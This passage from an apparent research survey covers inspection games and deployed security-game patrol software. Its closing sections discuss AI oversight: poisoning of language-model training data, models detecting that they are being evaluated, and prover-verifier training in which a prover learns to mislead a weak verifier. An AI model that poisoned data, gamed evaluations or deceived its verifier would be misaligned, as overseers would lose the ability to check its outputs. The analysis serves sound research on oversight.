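| All with checkpoints | −17% | −25% |
| Rotating checkpoints | −35% | −36% |
| Fixed checkpoints | −8% | −22% |

The last two rows are for stations that used their own officers. The first row also includes stations where special teams from district headquarters ran the checkpoints, and the estimated reductions there were somewhat smaller. The study's abstract attributes the reductions of 17 and 25 per cent to rotation, as did the 2019 working paper by Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, but the text and tables of the 2024 revision give these figures for all stations with checkpoints.

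Neither of the figures for fixed checkpoints differs reliably from zero. The evidence that rotation works better is fairly strong for accidents, where a difference this large would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time. For deaths, the observed difference would arise by chance almost half the time. A typical station had only one night-time accident a month and one death every two months, so even a large experiment provides little information about deaths.

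The accident records cover each station's whole area, so they include accidents on roads that drivers took to avoid the police. This makes them a better measure than arrests, which fall both when people stop driving drunk and when they change route. At fixed checkpoints, the police caught an average of 1.3 drunk drivers per night, and the number fell by about 0.1 each week. At rotating checkpoints, it hardly fell. Since fixed checkpoints had little effect on accidents, the most likely explanation for the decline is that drivers were avoiding those checkpoints and still driving drunk.

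But drunk drivers did not all move to the next-best road. In the week after the crackdown, the researchers asked every station to hold one last checkpoint at its chief's second-ranked location. Stations with no earlier checkpoints caught about two drunk drivers each. Stations that had rotated their checkpoints caught 63 per cent fewer. Those with fixed checkpoints caught about 32 per cent fewer, even though the police had never checked that road. The average drop for fixed stations was not statistically significant, but the drop was clearer at those that held the last checkpoint soon after the crackdown, and it faded over about 39 days. Only 60 per cent of stations carried out this final check.

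Banerjee and colleagues explain this result with a model of how drivers learn. They estimate that drivers who learned of a crackdown initially expected a 12 per cent chance of meeting a checkpoint on the second road on a given night, but only 6 per cent on the third. A driver who saw police on the main road would therefore avoid both the main and second roads and try the third. This would account for the poor results of fixed checkpoints, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers did not hold a final check on the third road.

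The experiment can also be described as a security game, using the model's estimates. Before the crackdown, the estimated shares of potential drunk drivers on the three roads were 26, 25 and 21 per cent. When targets are almost equally attractive, a defender does best to cover them almost equally. If the third road had been much less attractive, fixed checkpoints might have done as well as rotating ones. The result therefore applies to places where offenders have good alternatives.

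The rotating checkpoints also differed from the fixed ones in timing. Rotating teams came on random days, while fixed teams kept to the same weekday when possible. Some of the benefit of rotation may have come from the unpredictable timing, and the design can't separate that effect from the effect of changing locations.

Displacement can also bias an experiment's results if it crosses into the comparison group. If drivers took their drinking to neighbouring police districts, accidents would rise there and the crackdown would look more effective than it was. Banerjee and colleagues found no effect on neighbouring stations. In Chile, fishermen might have sold their surplus hake in uninspected markets. Markets that shared suppliers or customers with inspected ones seem to have sold slightly less hake, though the estimates are imprecise. Fishermen who supplied inspected markets were also 24 percentage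 points more likely to report lower earnings than in the previous September, which suggests that they had not found other buyers.

### What drivers expected

Nobody told the drivers in Rajasthan or the vendors in Chile the enforcers' rule, so they had to learn it from experience. Banerjee and colleagues considered announcing the crackdown in some areas but could not be sure the news would reach every driver in time, so they simulated the announcement instead.

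In the simulations, the police have 20 checkpoints to use within 120 days. The results show which campaign length and which share of checkpoints on the main road reduce drunk driving most.

| What drivers believe | Announced in advance? | Best length | Share on main road | Drop in drunk driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in Rajasthan | No | 100 days | 40% | 67% |
| Same as in Rajasthan | Yes | 105 days | 40% | 72% |
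| Correct on average | No | 20 days | 90% | 97% |
| Correct on average | Yes | Over 22 days | 5–95% | 100% |

The drivers in Rajasthan expected any crackdown to be short, with about a one in five chance of ending after each night. They also thought the police were unlikely to check the third road. The best campaign therefore has to be long and spread out to convince drivers that the police are checking every road and will keep doing so.

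Drivers with correct beliefs already know how long a crackdown lasts and that it covers every road, so the police only have to show them that one has begun. The fastest way to do this is to put 90 per cent of the checkpoints on the road with the most drunk driving. The remaining 10 per cent still matter because, without them, drivers would know that the other roads had no checkpoints.

These figures support the idea that a rule deters more when people know it, but they depend heavily on the model. Its estimate of the harm to a driver from meeting a checkpoint has a standard error almost as large as the estimate itself. There had also been almost no enforcement before, so the researchers had no data on drivers with long experience of it. The predicted drops of 97 and 100 per cent are therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

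Publicity also creates a temptation like the one in the inspection game. If an announcement provides most of the deterrence, the police can save effort by announcing crackdowns they never carry out. Banerjee and colleagues point out that citizens would come to expect this, and they leave the consequences to future research.

Sticking to a schedule is difficult even without that temptation. The police in Rajasthan carried out only about 63 per cent of the checkpoints the researchers assigned, and the share was lowest at stations meant to hold three a week. Drivers were therefore learning about a weaker rule than the researchers had planned. An overseer that plans no margin in its inspection rate may fall below the threshold because some inspections don't happen.

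### Random inspections that ignore information

Officials in Gujarat have long decided for themselves which factories to inspect. Pollution there is high despite strict limits. Regulators can close a plant or cut off its utilities, but they have too few qualified inspectors to visit every plant often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test whether more inspections, assigned at random, would improve compliance.

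The sample was 960 highly polluting plants in three districts. The researchers randomly chose 481 of them for extra inspections, according to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a project summary from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials of social policies. Each of these plants was guaranteed one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 0.66 chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. The regulator could not choose which of these plants got the extra inspections.

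Inspections of the treated plants more than doubled, but those plants complied only slightly more often than the others. Duflo and colleagues think the reason was poor targeting, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than inspections of plants that officials chose.

The experiment increased the number of inspections and also took away officials' choice of which plants to inspect, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effects of these changes. To do that, the researchers built a model in which the regulator receives a rough signal of each plant's pollution and directs its inspections to reduce pollution as much as possible. They used the experiment to estimate the model's main parameters. In the estimated model, when officials choose, half the plants get fewer than one inspection a year, while those that look dirtiest may get ten. In simulations, the inspections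 that officials chose reduced pollution three times more than the same number of random ones.

Duflo and colleagues add that the regulator's information was still poor, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. So even poor information can help a regulator a lot when a few plants cause much of the harm.

Choosing plants at random can waste inspections. Suppose an overseer can make five inspections a day among 100 plants, and each plant loses 9 if caught violating. Ninety of the plants gain 0.1 from an undetected violation, and the other ten gain 4. By the formula for the inspection game, the ninety comply if their chance of inspection is above 1.1 per cent, and the ten comply if it is above 30.8 per cent. If the overseer draws plants at random, each has a 5 per cent chance of inspection, which is far more than the ninety need but far too low to deter the ten with the most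 to gain.

The overseer could instead inspect the ten plants with the larger gain at a rate of 31 per cent and the rest at 1.2 per cent. This takes about 4.2 inspections a day and deters every plant. If poor information means that only five of the ten plants it singles out have the larger gain, the five high-gain plants it missed will violate, half as many as under the uniform rule.

The better rule in this example is also random, and the overseer can commit to it. The Gujarat experiment is therefore evidence against random inspections that treat all plants alike, but it doesn't show that an overseer should avoid committing to a random rule. A regulator could publish a formula that gives plants with worse records a higher chance of inspection, then draw plants at random using those chances. The regulator would lose only the knowledge that officials can't put into a formula, such as an inspector's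 suspicion about a particular site.

J-PAL notes that officials with discretion may follow their personal goals instead of the policy. The simulations assume that officials choose plants to reduce pollution, so an agency whose officials protect certain plants would gain less from discretion than estimated. The finding that inspections officials chose caught more extreme violators does not depend on that assumption, and it suggests that officials in Gujarat used their discretion at least partly as intended.

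Even honest officials may be unable to deter violations completely. If the dirtiest plants cleaned up, officials who could choose freely would see little point in visiting them and would inspect others instead, and the dirtiest plants could then start polluting again. The same problem keeps the violation rate above zero in the inspection game without commitment. A regulator could combine the two approaches, somewhat as in Iakovlev's partial commitment, by guaranteeing every plant a minimum chance of inspection and letting officials choose the remaining visits. In the example, a minimum daily chance of 1.2 per cent for each of the 100 plants would use 1.2 of the five daily inspections. Officials would need about three of the remaining 3.8 to deter the ten plants with the most to gain, provided that they kept visiting those plants once the plants began to comply.

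## What deployed security games show

In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring Over Routes) to set monitoring probabilities and draw schedules from them, much as a regulator might for daily plant inspections. Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California built ARMOR and later built systems for air marshals, the Coast Guard, train police and wildlife rangers. Most of these systems solve a security game, in which a defender commits to coverage probabilities and an attacker then picks a target. Nearly all of the many evaluations of these systems come from the people who built them.

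### From expert estimates to a daily schedule

ARMOR chooses which roads into the airport get vehicle checkpoints and, since November 2007, which terminals get dog patrols. Pita, Jain and colleagues explain in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that the process starts with police estimates of what each side would gain or lose from an attack. The program needs these estimates for each road and each type of attacker, with and without a checkpoint on that road. They depend on the damage an attacker could do by that road, the attacker's skill and money, and the chance that a checkpoint would catch the attacker, which falls when traffic is heavy. Even a captured attacker may gain something from the publicity.

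The police described four types of attacker and how likely each was. A solver called DOBSS finds the mixed strategy that gives the police the highest average payoff, assuming that every type knows the probabilities and either attacks its best target or stays away. The airport's games are small enough to solve exactly. In the largest, the police had 784 ways to place their dogs and each attacker had eight options. DOBSS solved it for all four types within 80 seconds, while an older method could solve it for only two in 20 minutes.

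Finally, the program draws a schedule at random. Suppose the police can put checkpoints on two of three roads, and roads A and B lead to more valuable targets than road C. Pita and colleagues give a plausible solution in which the program picks A and B 70 per cent of the time, A and C 15 per cent, and B and C 15 per cent. Roads A and B each have a checkpoint 85 per cent of the time, and road C has one 30 per cent of the time. If the program picked each pair equally often, every road would have a checkpoint two thirds of the time.

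The police can override the draw, for example after a tip-off. If they forbid checkpoints on road C, the program always picks A and B, and an attacker who notices can safely use C. ARMOR warns them when they block a choice that should be common or force one that should be rare, but it doesn't stop them, so the commitment depends on their restraint. Taylor and colleagues report that users had not changed the recommended schedules, and *Security Applications* describes overrides as rare but important for winning the organization's acceptance. Officers also disliked an early version that planned the dog patrols in great detail, and preferred a looser schedule that left them room to respond to events.

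### Air marshals, ports, trains and parks

The US Federal Air Marshals Service has to divide its marshals among tens of thousands of flights. In October 2009 it began piloting a system called IRIS (Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling). Even with 20 marshals and 1,000 flights, there are about 10⁴¹ possible assignments, according to *Game Theory and Security*, a lecture on these projects (Tambe, 2022). IRIS avoids listing them all by starting with a few assignments, solving that small game, and then finding and adding another assignment that would improve the result. It repeats this until no addition helps, by which time it has considered only about 1,000 assignments. The designers also had to ask experts fewer questions, because a full description of the game could require hundreds of thousands of separate estimates.

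The U.S. Coast Guard's *Resource Allocation Modeling Through Game Theory* (2012) says the service built its system, PROTECT, because people who schedule patrols by hand fall into patterns of time, route and activity that an observer can exploit. The Coast Guard guards 361 ports. PROTECT started in 2011 and, according to Tambe, was in use until 2017. It later covered ferries, which are harder to guard because they move. PROTECT models an attacker who sometimes makes mistakes, as in quantal response equilibrium.

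TRUSTS, a system for trains in Los Angeles, allows for patrols that fall behind schedule. PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) moves furthest from the original model. It uses the snares that rangers found on past patrols to learn where poachers are likely to set more, based on features such as animal density, slope, and distance to roads and villages. It does not assume that poachers respond perfectly to the rangers' plan.

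### Scores computed from the model

The easiest way to evaluate a schedule is to compute its payoff in the game that produced it. Pita and colleagues compared ARMOR's schedules with uniform random ones, which choose every option equally often. With one checkpoint and two attacker types, one with a probability of 10 per cent and the other 90 per cent, the police's payoff was −1.72 under ARMOR's schedule and −2.11 under the uniform one. The difference was larger for dog patrols. On one Friday, the payoff for six dog teams was 4.50 under ARMOR's schedule and −1.47 under a uniform one. Even three teams did better under ARMOR's schedule, at 1.37, than six did under the uniform one.

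No other schedule could have beaten the solver's in these results, because the solver selects the schedule with the highest payoff in the model. The comparison is still useful for judging the size of the gain, provided the police estimated the payoffs well.

Taylor and colleagues tested whether errors in those estimates would matter. They quadrupled the police's losses from successful attacks, and the schedules hardly changed. This was a mild test, because the defender's losses don't affect the best coverage in simple security games. A mistake about what attackers want is more dangerous, and they acknowledge that arbitrary changes in payoffs can change the best schedule arbitrarily. In Pita and colleagues' tests, the schedule was not very sensitive to the mix of two attacker types, except when the attacker was almost certain to be one type.

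The Coast Guard evaluation in Boston used real patrols, but the utility came from the model. Tambe reports that the defender's expected utility rose by 350 per cent after the Coast Guard started using PROTECT. A percentage change in utility has no clear meaning because the zero point is arbitrary. For example, a rise from 1 to 4.5 is an increase of 350 per cent. If the analyst adds 10 to every payoff, which changes nothing about the game, the same improvement is an increase of 32 per cent.

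Other tests used attackers who did not follow the model exactly. In *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications*, a 2014 interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Tambe describes simulations in which a learning program searched the schedules for patterns before attacking. The game-theoretic schedules protected targets better than schedules that imitated human schedulers. They also beat uniform schedules in laboratory tests against paid volunteers, whether or not the volunteers could observe the defence.

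### Expert reviewers and mock attackers

Security officials have been enthusiastic. The airport's police director told Taylor and colleagues that ARMOR "makes travelers safer", and a study by Israeli transport-security experts called it a key part of the airport's defences. Tambe, citing testimony from the US Government Accountability Office, reports that IRIS outperformed an expert human scheduler over six months.

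The most careful expert comparison took place on the Los Angeles trains. Human schedulers and the software each planned a day of patrols for 90 officers, and the human schedulers needed almost a day to write one schedule. Outside evaluators scored the software's plan significantly higher. They didn't know who or what had produced each plan, so enthusiasm for new technology can't explain the result. But they judged the patrols on paper, and an expert can overlook the same weakness that a scheduler did.

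The Coast Guard also tested PROTECT with teams of mock attackers. According to the MIRI interview, these teams watched the port and planned attacks before and after the system was introduced, and their reports indicated stronger deterrence afterwards. This test is closer than the others to the situation in the model, because the teams had to observe the patrols and respond to them. But the Coast Guard may also have changed something else that made the second exercise harder, and Tambe gives no figures for the size of the difference.

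### Guns, snares and fare evaders

The police at Los Angeles airport reported more arrests for drugs and concealed firearms after they started using ARMOR. In January 2009, checkpoint officers found firearms in seven stops, including 22 guns in one stop.

The increase is hard to attribute to the software. Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day, left it in place all day, and rotated through the locations in a fixed order. Afterwards they ran several checkpoints and moved them during the day, partly because their budget had grown. Police would find more guns with more checkpoints even if the locations were no better. Pita and colleagues also caution that this was not a controlled experiment. Most people who drive to an airport with a gun have probably not studied the checkpoints, so they are poor proxies for the attackers in the model.

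Rangers at the Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia found 521 snares a month while using PAWS in 2019, compared with 101 a month in 2018. But rangers will also find more snares if they patrol more or if poachers set more. In an earlier pilot, rangers searched two areas of nine square kilometres that they had seldom patrolled and found a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and ten antelope snares.

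Larger field tests of PAWS allowed a better comparison. In three parks in Uganda and Cambodia, rangers patrolled areas that the software had rated as high or low risk, and in some parks medium risk. Each test covered 24 areas, and the tests ran for about six months. Rangers found more snares per square kilometre patrolled in the high-risk areas, so extra patrolling doesn't explain the difference. The software can therefore predict where poachers have been. The tests don't show whether poachers set fewer snares once rangers patrolled by those predictions, or moved elsewhere.

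The trial closest to a controlled experiment on the defender's schedule was also on the Los Angeles trains. Over 21 days of patrols, officers checked fares using either the game-theoretic schedule or a uniform random one. The designers let human experts adjust the random schedule with real-time intelligence to make the comparison fairer. Officers on the game-theoretic schedule caught significantly more fare evaders. Tambe describes the conditions as identical, which sets this trial apart from the before-and-after counts.

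The trial counted the people caught, which doesn't measure how many people evaded fares. Officers catch more evaders if they go where evasion is common, but fewer if their presence persuades people to buy tickets. In Rajasthan, researchers avoided this ambiguity by counting road accidents. Counting all unpaid journeys, including those on trains without officers, would have avoided it here. Passengers also had only three weeks to learn the patrol rule, so the trial mostly tested how well the schedule found people who were already evading fares.

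### Why nobody can count the attacks that did not happen

Taylor and colleagues set out a framework for evaluating deployed security games, partly because the usual tools of computer science, such as proofs and running times, don't measure whether an airport is safer. They sort evaluations into six types: mathematical analysis, simulation, laboratory studies, natural experiments, tests of the working system, and expert judgement. Tests of the working system require fewer assumptions than mathematical analysis, but they take a lot of effort, are hard to repeat and may involve only a few trials. Someone could also be shot during a mock attack on an airport, so the organizers have to warn some of the guards, which makes the test less realistic.

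The police would most like to know how often attacks occur and how much damage they do, but serious attacks are too rare to show whether ARMOR changes either. Suppose an airport without ARMOR suffered one attack every ten years, far more than most airports do, and ARMOR halved that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, researchers would have to follow about 46 airports with the system and 46 without it for ten years.

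Turning the system off on randomly chosen days would give a clean comparison, but Taylor and colleagues consider this impractical at best and unethical at worst. Much of the relevant data is also secret. They suggest comparing the number of suspects stopped at checkpoints with the number stopped by other methods. If checkpoint stops rose while other stops stayed level or fell, the checkpoints would probably have improved. But researchers could not get those arrest figures, and nobody knows how many weapons passed through the checkpoints undetected.

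Even complete records would leave out people who gave up on an attack after watching the airport. Taylor and colleagues suggest giving attackers in the model the option to "stay home" or attack somewhere else, to estimate how many the patrols would deter, but that estimate would again depend on the payoffs the experts supplied. Whether the patrols succeed also depends on whose safety the researchers are measuring, because an attacker who chooses another target spares the airport but may still harm the country.

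### Where the $100 million comes from

Despite these difficulties, supporters often put a monetary value on the record. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) write in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* that security games have saved the US government more than $100 million. The paper, co-written by Tambe, cites two benefit-cost studies by researchers at CREATE, a University of Southern California centre that the Department of Homeland Security funds. CREATE also supported the development of ARMOR and PROTECT, so the studies are not independent audits.

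In a later summary of the centre's work, von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, report these estimates:

| System | Cost | Median net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | $1.1 million | $29.0 million |
| PROTECT | $0.7 million | $35.5 million |
| IRIS | $1.8 million | $529.8 million |

ARMOR and PROTECT together come to $64.5 million, so the claim of more than $100 million depends on IRIS.

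*Benefit-Cost Analysis of Tools, Technologies, and Knowledge Products (TTKPs)* (Maya, 2019) estimates that ARMOR's benefits total about $31.8 million over ten years, with more than 95 per cent coming from reduced staffing. The estimate assumes that the airport needed four police teams without the software and two with it. At regular pay, this lowers the annual cost from $5.39 million to $2.70 million. Allowing for overtime, the saving is $3.03 million a year. Extra seizures of drugs and weapons add $145,000 a year.

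Maya gives no source for the halving. It matches the computed result that three dog teams can do better than six, but that result concerns payoffs in a model. The halving also fits poorly with Taylor and colleagues' account, in which the police had a larger budget and ran more checkpoints after ARMOR arrived. The most natural reading is that, without the software, the airport would have needed twice as many teams for the same level of security. If so, the $29 million is mainly an estimate of spending the airport avoided, and its actual spending may not have fallen.

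The PROTECT estimate puts a value on the reduction in the ports' vulnerability. It covers six years of past use and four years of expected future use. Tambe says PROTECT's use ended in 2017, so much of the expected benefit may never have occurred.

The relevant study for IRIS is Farrow and von Winterfeldt's *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020), which uses an economic model of costs and risk reduction to value airport patrols and the assignment of air marshals to international flights. Under a "rationality assumption", analysts can value a relative improvement in security without knowing how secure the flights were initially. Presumably the assumption is that the government spends on security until another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of security. Software that makes a $100 million programme 10 per cent more effective is then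 worth roughly $10 million a year, whether or not anyone plans an attack. If the government spends too much on air marshals, the method overstates the software's value. The study also reports large uncertainties about how much the risk fell.

The other study that Kim and colleagues cite, *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research* (2019), covers ten research products for the Coast Guard. Maya's figures for ten such products total $386 million, but a model of coastal flooding accounts for two thirds of that, and ARMOR and PROTECT account for about a sixth.

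The claim therefore combines an estimate of avoided wages with modelled values for security that nobody has observed directly. Von Winterfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that such analyses are possible to an order of magnitude, and that estimating performance before the new tool arrived is difficult but essential. Even if the benefits were a tenth of these estimates, all three systems would still be worth more than they cost. That is a reasonable case for buying inexpensive scheduling software, but weak evidence that the software stops attacks.

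### Randomness, weighting and commitment

A system like ARMOR could help by making the schedule hard to predict, sending more patrols to more important targets, and letting attackers know that the defender will follow a fixed rule. Only the last is the advantage of moving first. The table lists what differed in each of the main comparisons.

| Comparison | Predictability | Weighting of targets | Visible commitment | Other differences |
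|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR and uniform random schedules, computed | Similar | Yes | No | None |
| Airport before and after ARMOR | Yes | Yes | Yes | More checkpoints, larger budget |
| Boston patrols before and after PROTECT | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Changes over time |
| Software and human plans for 90 train officers | Yes | Yes | No | None known |
| Fare checks by game-theoretic and uniform schedules | Similar | Yes | No | Human intelligence added to the uniform schedule |

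Better weighting has the clearest support, because both the computed comparisons and the fare trial compared it with a random schedule. Unpredictability plausibly helped at the airport, since the old sequence of checkpoints repeated and an attacker who had learned it would have known where the next one would be. But the before-and-after comparisons can't separate its effect from those of the other changes. The experiment in Chilean fish markets is better evidence on unpredictability.

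No evaluation of a deployed security game has isolated the effect of commitment. The police could do this by using the same probabilities at two similar sites and announcing the rule at only one. They could also let officers override the random draw freely at one site and require them to follow it at the other.

Publicity was the closest ARMOR came to an announcement. Television stations, the *Los Angeles Times* and *Newsweek* covered the system, and experts told Taylor and colleagues that its visibility helped to deter attackers. Potential attackers could learn from the coverage that the checkpoints were random, but they would have had to work out the probabilities by watching. Judging by Pita and colleagues' records, that would have been hard. During one shift, five checkpoint locations shared what appear to be 21 placements a week. Location 4 had none in the first week and three in the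 second, while location 2 went from one to five. Someone who watched for only the first week would have concluded that location 4 was never guarded.

Where Korzhyk and colleagues' theorem applies, the coverage a defender would commit to is a sensible choice even if no attacker observes it, so a patrol schedule's success is not evidence that commitment helped.

### Security games for auditing AI

Kim and colleagues propose the same approach for overseeing AI systems. Their paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and contains no experiments. They argue that AI safety research focuses on the model and neglects the people and institutions around it, such as annotators, auditors and developers, who may have their own incentives. Like a police force with too few dogs, an auditor with limited time should commit to a random inspection plan weighted by possible harm.

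The first use is checking training data. Companies often train language models on people's judgements of which answer is better, and an annotator can submit false judgements to change how the model behaves. Kim and colleagues cite research in which poisoning 1 to 5 per cent of such preference data noticeably shifted a model's outputs. In other research, about 250 poisoned examples were enough to corrupt a model during its initial training, however large the dataset. The annotator acts before the auditor inspects the data, but the auditor still leads if it has already committed to an inspection policy and the annotator knows something about that policy.

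An auditor that checks a random 1 per cent of a dataset containing 250 poisoned examples has a 92 per cent chance of inspecting at least one of them. If it recognizes a poisoned example only one time in ten, its chance of finding any falls to 22 per cent. Removing the few it finds leaves almost all the others in place. Covering a target in a security game protects it, but finding a poisoned example protects the model only if the auditor can trace the example to its source and discard the rest. Finding one deters the annotator only if being caught has consequences, and an anonymous crowdsourcing worker may have little to lose.

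The second use is deciding what to test before a model's release. Reviewers can't cover every subject, and a mistake in medicine may do more harm than one in programming even if it happens less often. The game would assign subjects to human experts and weaker AI models, who would test them with ordinary methods, such as trying to provoke harmful answers. The third use is deciding which of several models should handle each task. A company could send risky tasks to its most reliable model more often, while accounting for users who look for tasks that go to a weaker one.

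In both of these uses, Kim and colleagues allow the "attacker" to be either a malicious person or nature, meaning failures that occur without anyone choosing where. The difference matters because nature doesn't respond to an audit plan. Suppose one reviewer divides their time between medicine and programming. An undetected failure does 8 units of harm in medicine and 2 in programming, and review always catches a failure. Against an attacker who wants to do the most harm, the reviewer should spend 80 per cent of the time on medicine, which holds the expected harm to 1.6 in either subject. But if nine in ten failures occur in programming regardless of the plan, spending all the time on programming reduces the expected harm to 0.8, so planning for an attacker who doesn't exist doubles the expected harm. The opposite mistake is worse, because an attacker can then do 8 units of harm in medicine,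 where there is no review.

Attackers will rarely know an auditor's exact policy. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that people can often learn which samples or annotators get a second check. They assume full observation to be cautious, reasoning that a policy that holds up when part of it leaks will probably hold up when less does. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but not a theorem. One annotator can corrupt many samples at once, so data poisoning resembles the earlier game with two simultaneous attacks, where the committed coverage was the better choice only if the attacker had some chance of seeing it. What attackers can observe therefore matters more here than it did for a single attack on a single terminal.

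Random testing loses its effectiveness when a model can recognize that it is being evaluated, because the model in effect knows whether it has been selected for a test. Kim and colleagues mention this ability as a reason to keep monitoring models after release. But they largely set this case aside in their proposal, because they treat people and institutions as the strategic players and avoid attributing agency to the model.

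Kim and colleagues acknowledge other difficulties. To set the payoffs, an auditor would need to know how much harm a given piece of bad data causes, despite noisy labels, colluding annotators and data that changes over time. For evaluation, the weights should reflect rare disasters as well as average errors. Human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests also make different kinds of mistakes, and many tasks have several steps, so it isn't obvious what counts as a target. For deployment, the risks of each model are often unknown, the range of tasks is open-ended, and the payoffs can shift quickly.

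These difficulties weaken the appeal to a "proven track record". The airport had a handful of roads and terminals, and police officers who could say which ones mattered most. An AI auditor has neither a short list of targets nor much experience of serious attacks to guide its estimates. PAWS may be a better precedent, because it learned where to look from earlier patrols. But rangers could count snares, and an auditor that learns only from the problems it finds may keep returning to the same places.

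Unlike airport police, AI auditors can test their methods safely. An auditor can plant poisoned examples in a copy of a dataset and count how many each inspection policy finds. It can also hire people to attack a test system and tell only half of them the policy. Comparing the two groups' results would directly measure the value of a visible commitment. The auditor can repeat such tests thousands of times without leaving a real target unguarded.

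## Training experiments with a weak verifier and a strong prover

Some researchers test AI overseers by training one neural network to get past another. In Anil and colleagues' prover-verifier game, the weak verifier is the overseer and the stronger prover is the optimizer. The prover sends the verifier a message, and the verifier then answers a yes-or-no question. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting a "yes", whether or not that answer is correct. Both therefore gain from a convincing proof when the true answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover gains only by misleading the verifier.

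Suppose a verifier must decide whether a large number has a factor other than 1 and itself. The prover can send such a factor, and the verifier can accept if the factor divides the number exactly. Finding the factor may take far more computing power than the verifier has, but checking it takes one division, and no message can make the verifier accept a prime number.

This rule is complete, because some prover can always get a yes when the right answer is yes. It is also sound, because no prover can get a yes when the right answer is no. A protocol with both properties is reliable. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that always outputs yes is complete and one that always outputs no is sound.

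### Eight orders of play

In every version of the game, the prover sends its message before the verifier answers. The versions differ in when each side fixes its strategy (for a neural network, its trained weights) and in when the two sides learn the instance, the particular question they face. Anil and colleagues worked through all eight possible orders.

| Order | Is every reliable protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a reliable protocol? | What can go wrong |
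|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, instance | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Verifier, instance, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both together, then instance | Yes | No | The two fail to coordinate |
| Prover, verifier, instance | No | No | The prover conveys nothing |
| Prover, instance, verifier | No | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Instance, then both together | No | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
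| Instance, verifier, prover | No | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Instance, prover, verifier | No | No | The verifier ignores the prover |

If the verifier knows the question before it fixes its strategy, it can ignore the prover and always say "yes" or always say "no", whichever is right for that question. A weak verifier in the real world wouldn't know which is right, but a verifier in training is told, so fitting it to a single labelled question would teach it nothing about checking proofs. This failure occurs even when the verifier commits before the prover, so moving first helps only if the verifier commits to one rule for every question it might face.

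If the prover commits first and the instance comes last, the prover does best by giving the verifier no useful information. The verifier states a probability that the answer is yes, and the prover's loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose half the answers are yes. If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier states a probability of 0 whenever the answer is no, which makes the prover's average loss infinite. If the prover always sends the same blank message, the verifier's best estimate is 0.5, and the prover's loss is 1 bit. Even partial information increases the loss. If the messages lead the verifier to state 0.9 half the time and 0.1 the other half, the prover's average loss is about 1.74 bits.

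This result depends on the form of the loss. A prover rewarded only for the verifier's average probability would score the same whether or not it was informative, since 0.9 and 0.1 also average 0.5, so training still wouldn't push it to be informative.

When the prover and verifier choose their strategies simultaneously, before seeing the instance, a reliable protocol is an equilibrium. There is also an equilibrium in which the prover sends useless messages and the verifier ignores them. The prover has no reason to improve messages that will be ignored, and the verifier has no reason to read useless ones.

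The verifier avoids all of these failures by committing to a rule before it knows either the question or the prover's strategy. The proof assumes that the verifier has at least one reliable rule available. If it commits to that rule, the prover's best response is to send a valid proof whenever the answer is yes, so the verifier makes no errors and its loss is zero. If it instead commits to a rule that gives some weight to an unreliable check, there is some question on which either no message can convince it of a correct yes, or some message can convince it of an incorrect yes, and the prover's best response is to send that message. The verifier's loss is then above zero, so committing to the reliable rule is better.

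### A commitment that nobody has to enforce

Anil and colleagues also prove that every equilibrium with the verifier leading is a Nash equilibrium. Once both sides follow a reliable protocol, the verifier can't gain by departing from it. The overseer in the inspection game, by contrast, needs something to bind it to its rule.

The difference arises because the prover keeps arguing for yes even when the answer is no, so the verifier always has false claims to catch and a reason to check. The game also leaves out the effort of checking. If checking took effort and false claims became rare, the verifier would have the same incentive to stop as the inspector. As the game stands, moving first helps the verifier reach the good equilibrium instead of the one where both sides ignore each other.

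### Freezing the verifier

A verifier can score well in training without being sound. It may have learned to recognize a habit in the current prover's messages that happens to go with false claims, and a different prover might not have that habit. Anil and colleagues therefore froze each trained verifier and attacked it both by continuing to train the prover against it and by directly optimizing the messages to convince it as much as possible.

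In the simpler of the two tasks, the verifier has to guess a hidden bit, 0 or 1, from the prover's message alone. The prover is trained to make it guess 1. The prover can choose among 16 messages, but one of them is available only when the bit is 1, so that message is a proof the prover can't forge. The other task uses pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, each containing a small plus sign that is either red or blue. The prover is trained to make the verifier answer "blue". The verifier can see only part of the picture, and the prover can use its message to tell it where to look.

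The frozen verifiers accepted every true claim in both tasks. In the bit task they also rejected every false claim under both attacks. In the picture task they rejected every false claim from the retrained prover and 99 per cent of those with directly optimized messages. When the picture contained no blue plus, the prover sent the location of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier checked that patch and rejected the claim.

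For comparison, the researchers trained other verifiers with a cooperative prover that always argued for the truth. These verifiers also accepted every true claim, but once frozen they rejected none of the false ones. (The paper's tables call this measure precision, but a verifier that accepts true claims can't have a precision of zero. The figures must be for specificity, the share of false claims rejected, which is the term in the captions.)

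The picture result is a best case because it comes from the best of four training runs, at the point where the verifier did best against optimized messages. The verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. There may also be deceptive messages that neither attack found.

### Language models that explain their answers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried the game on language models from the GPT-4 family in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They used school mathematics problems with known answers, and they wanted the solutions to be legible, meaning that a reader can easily check them.

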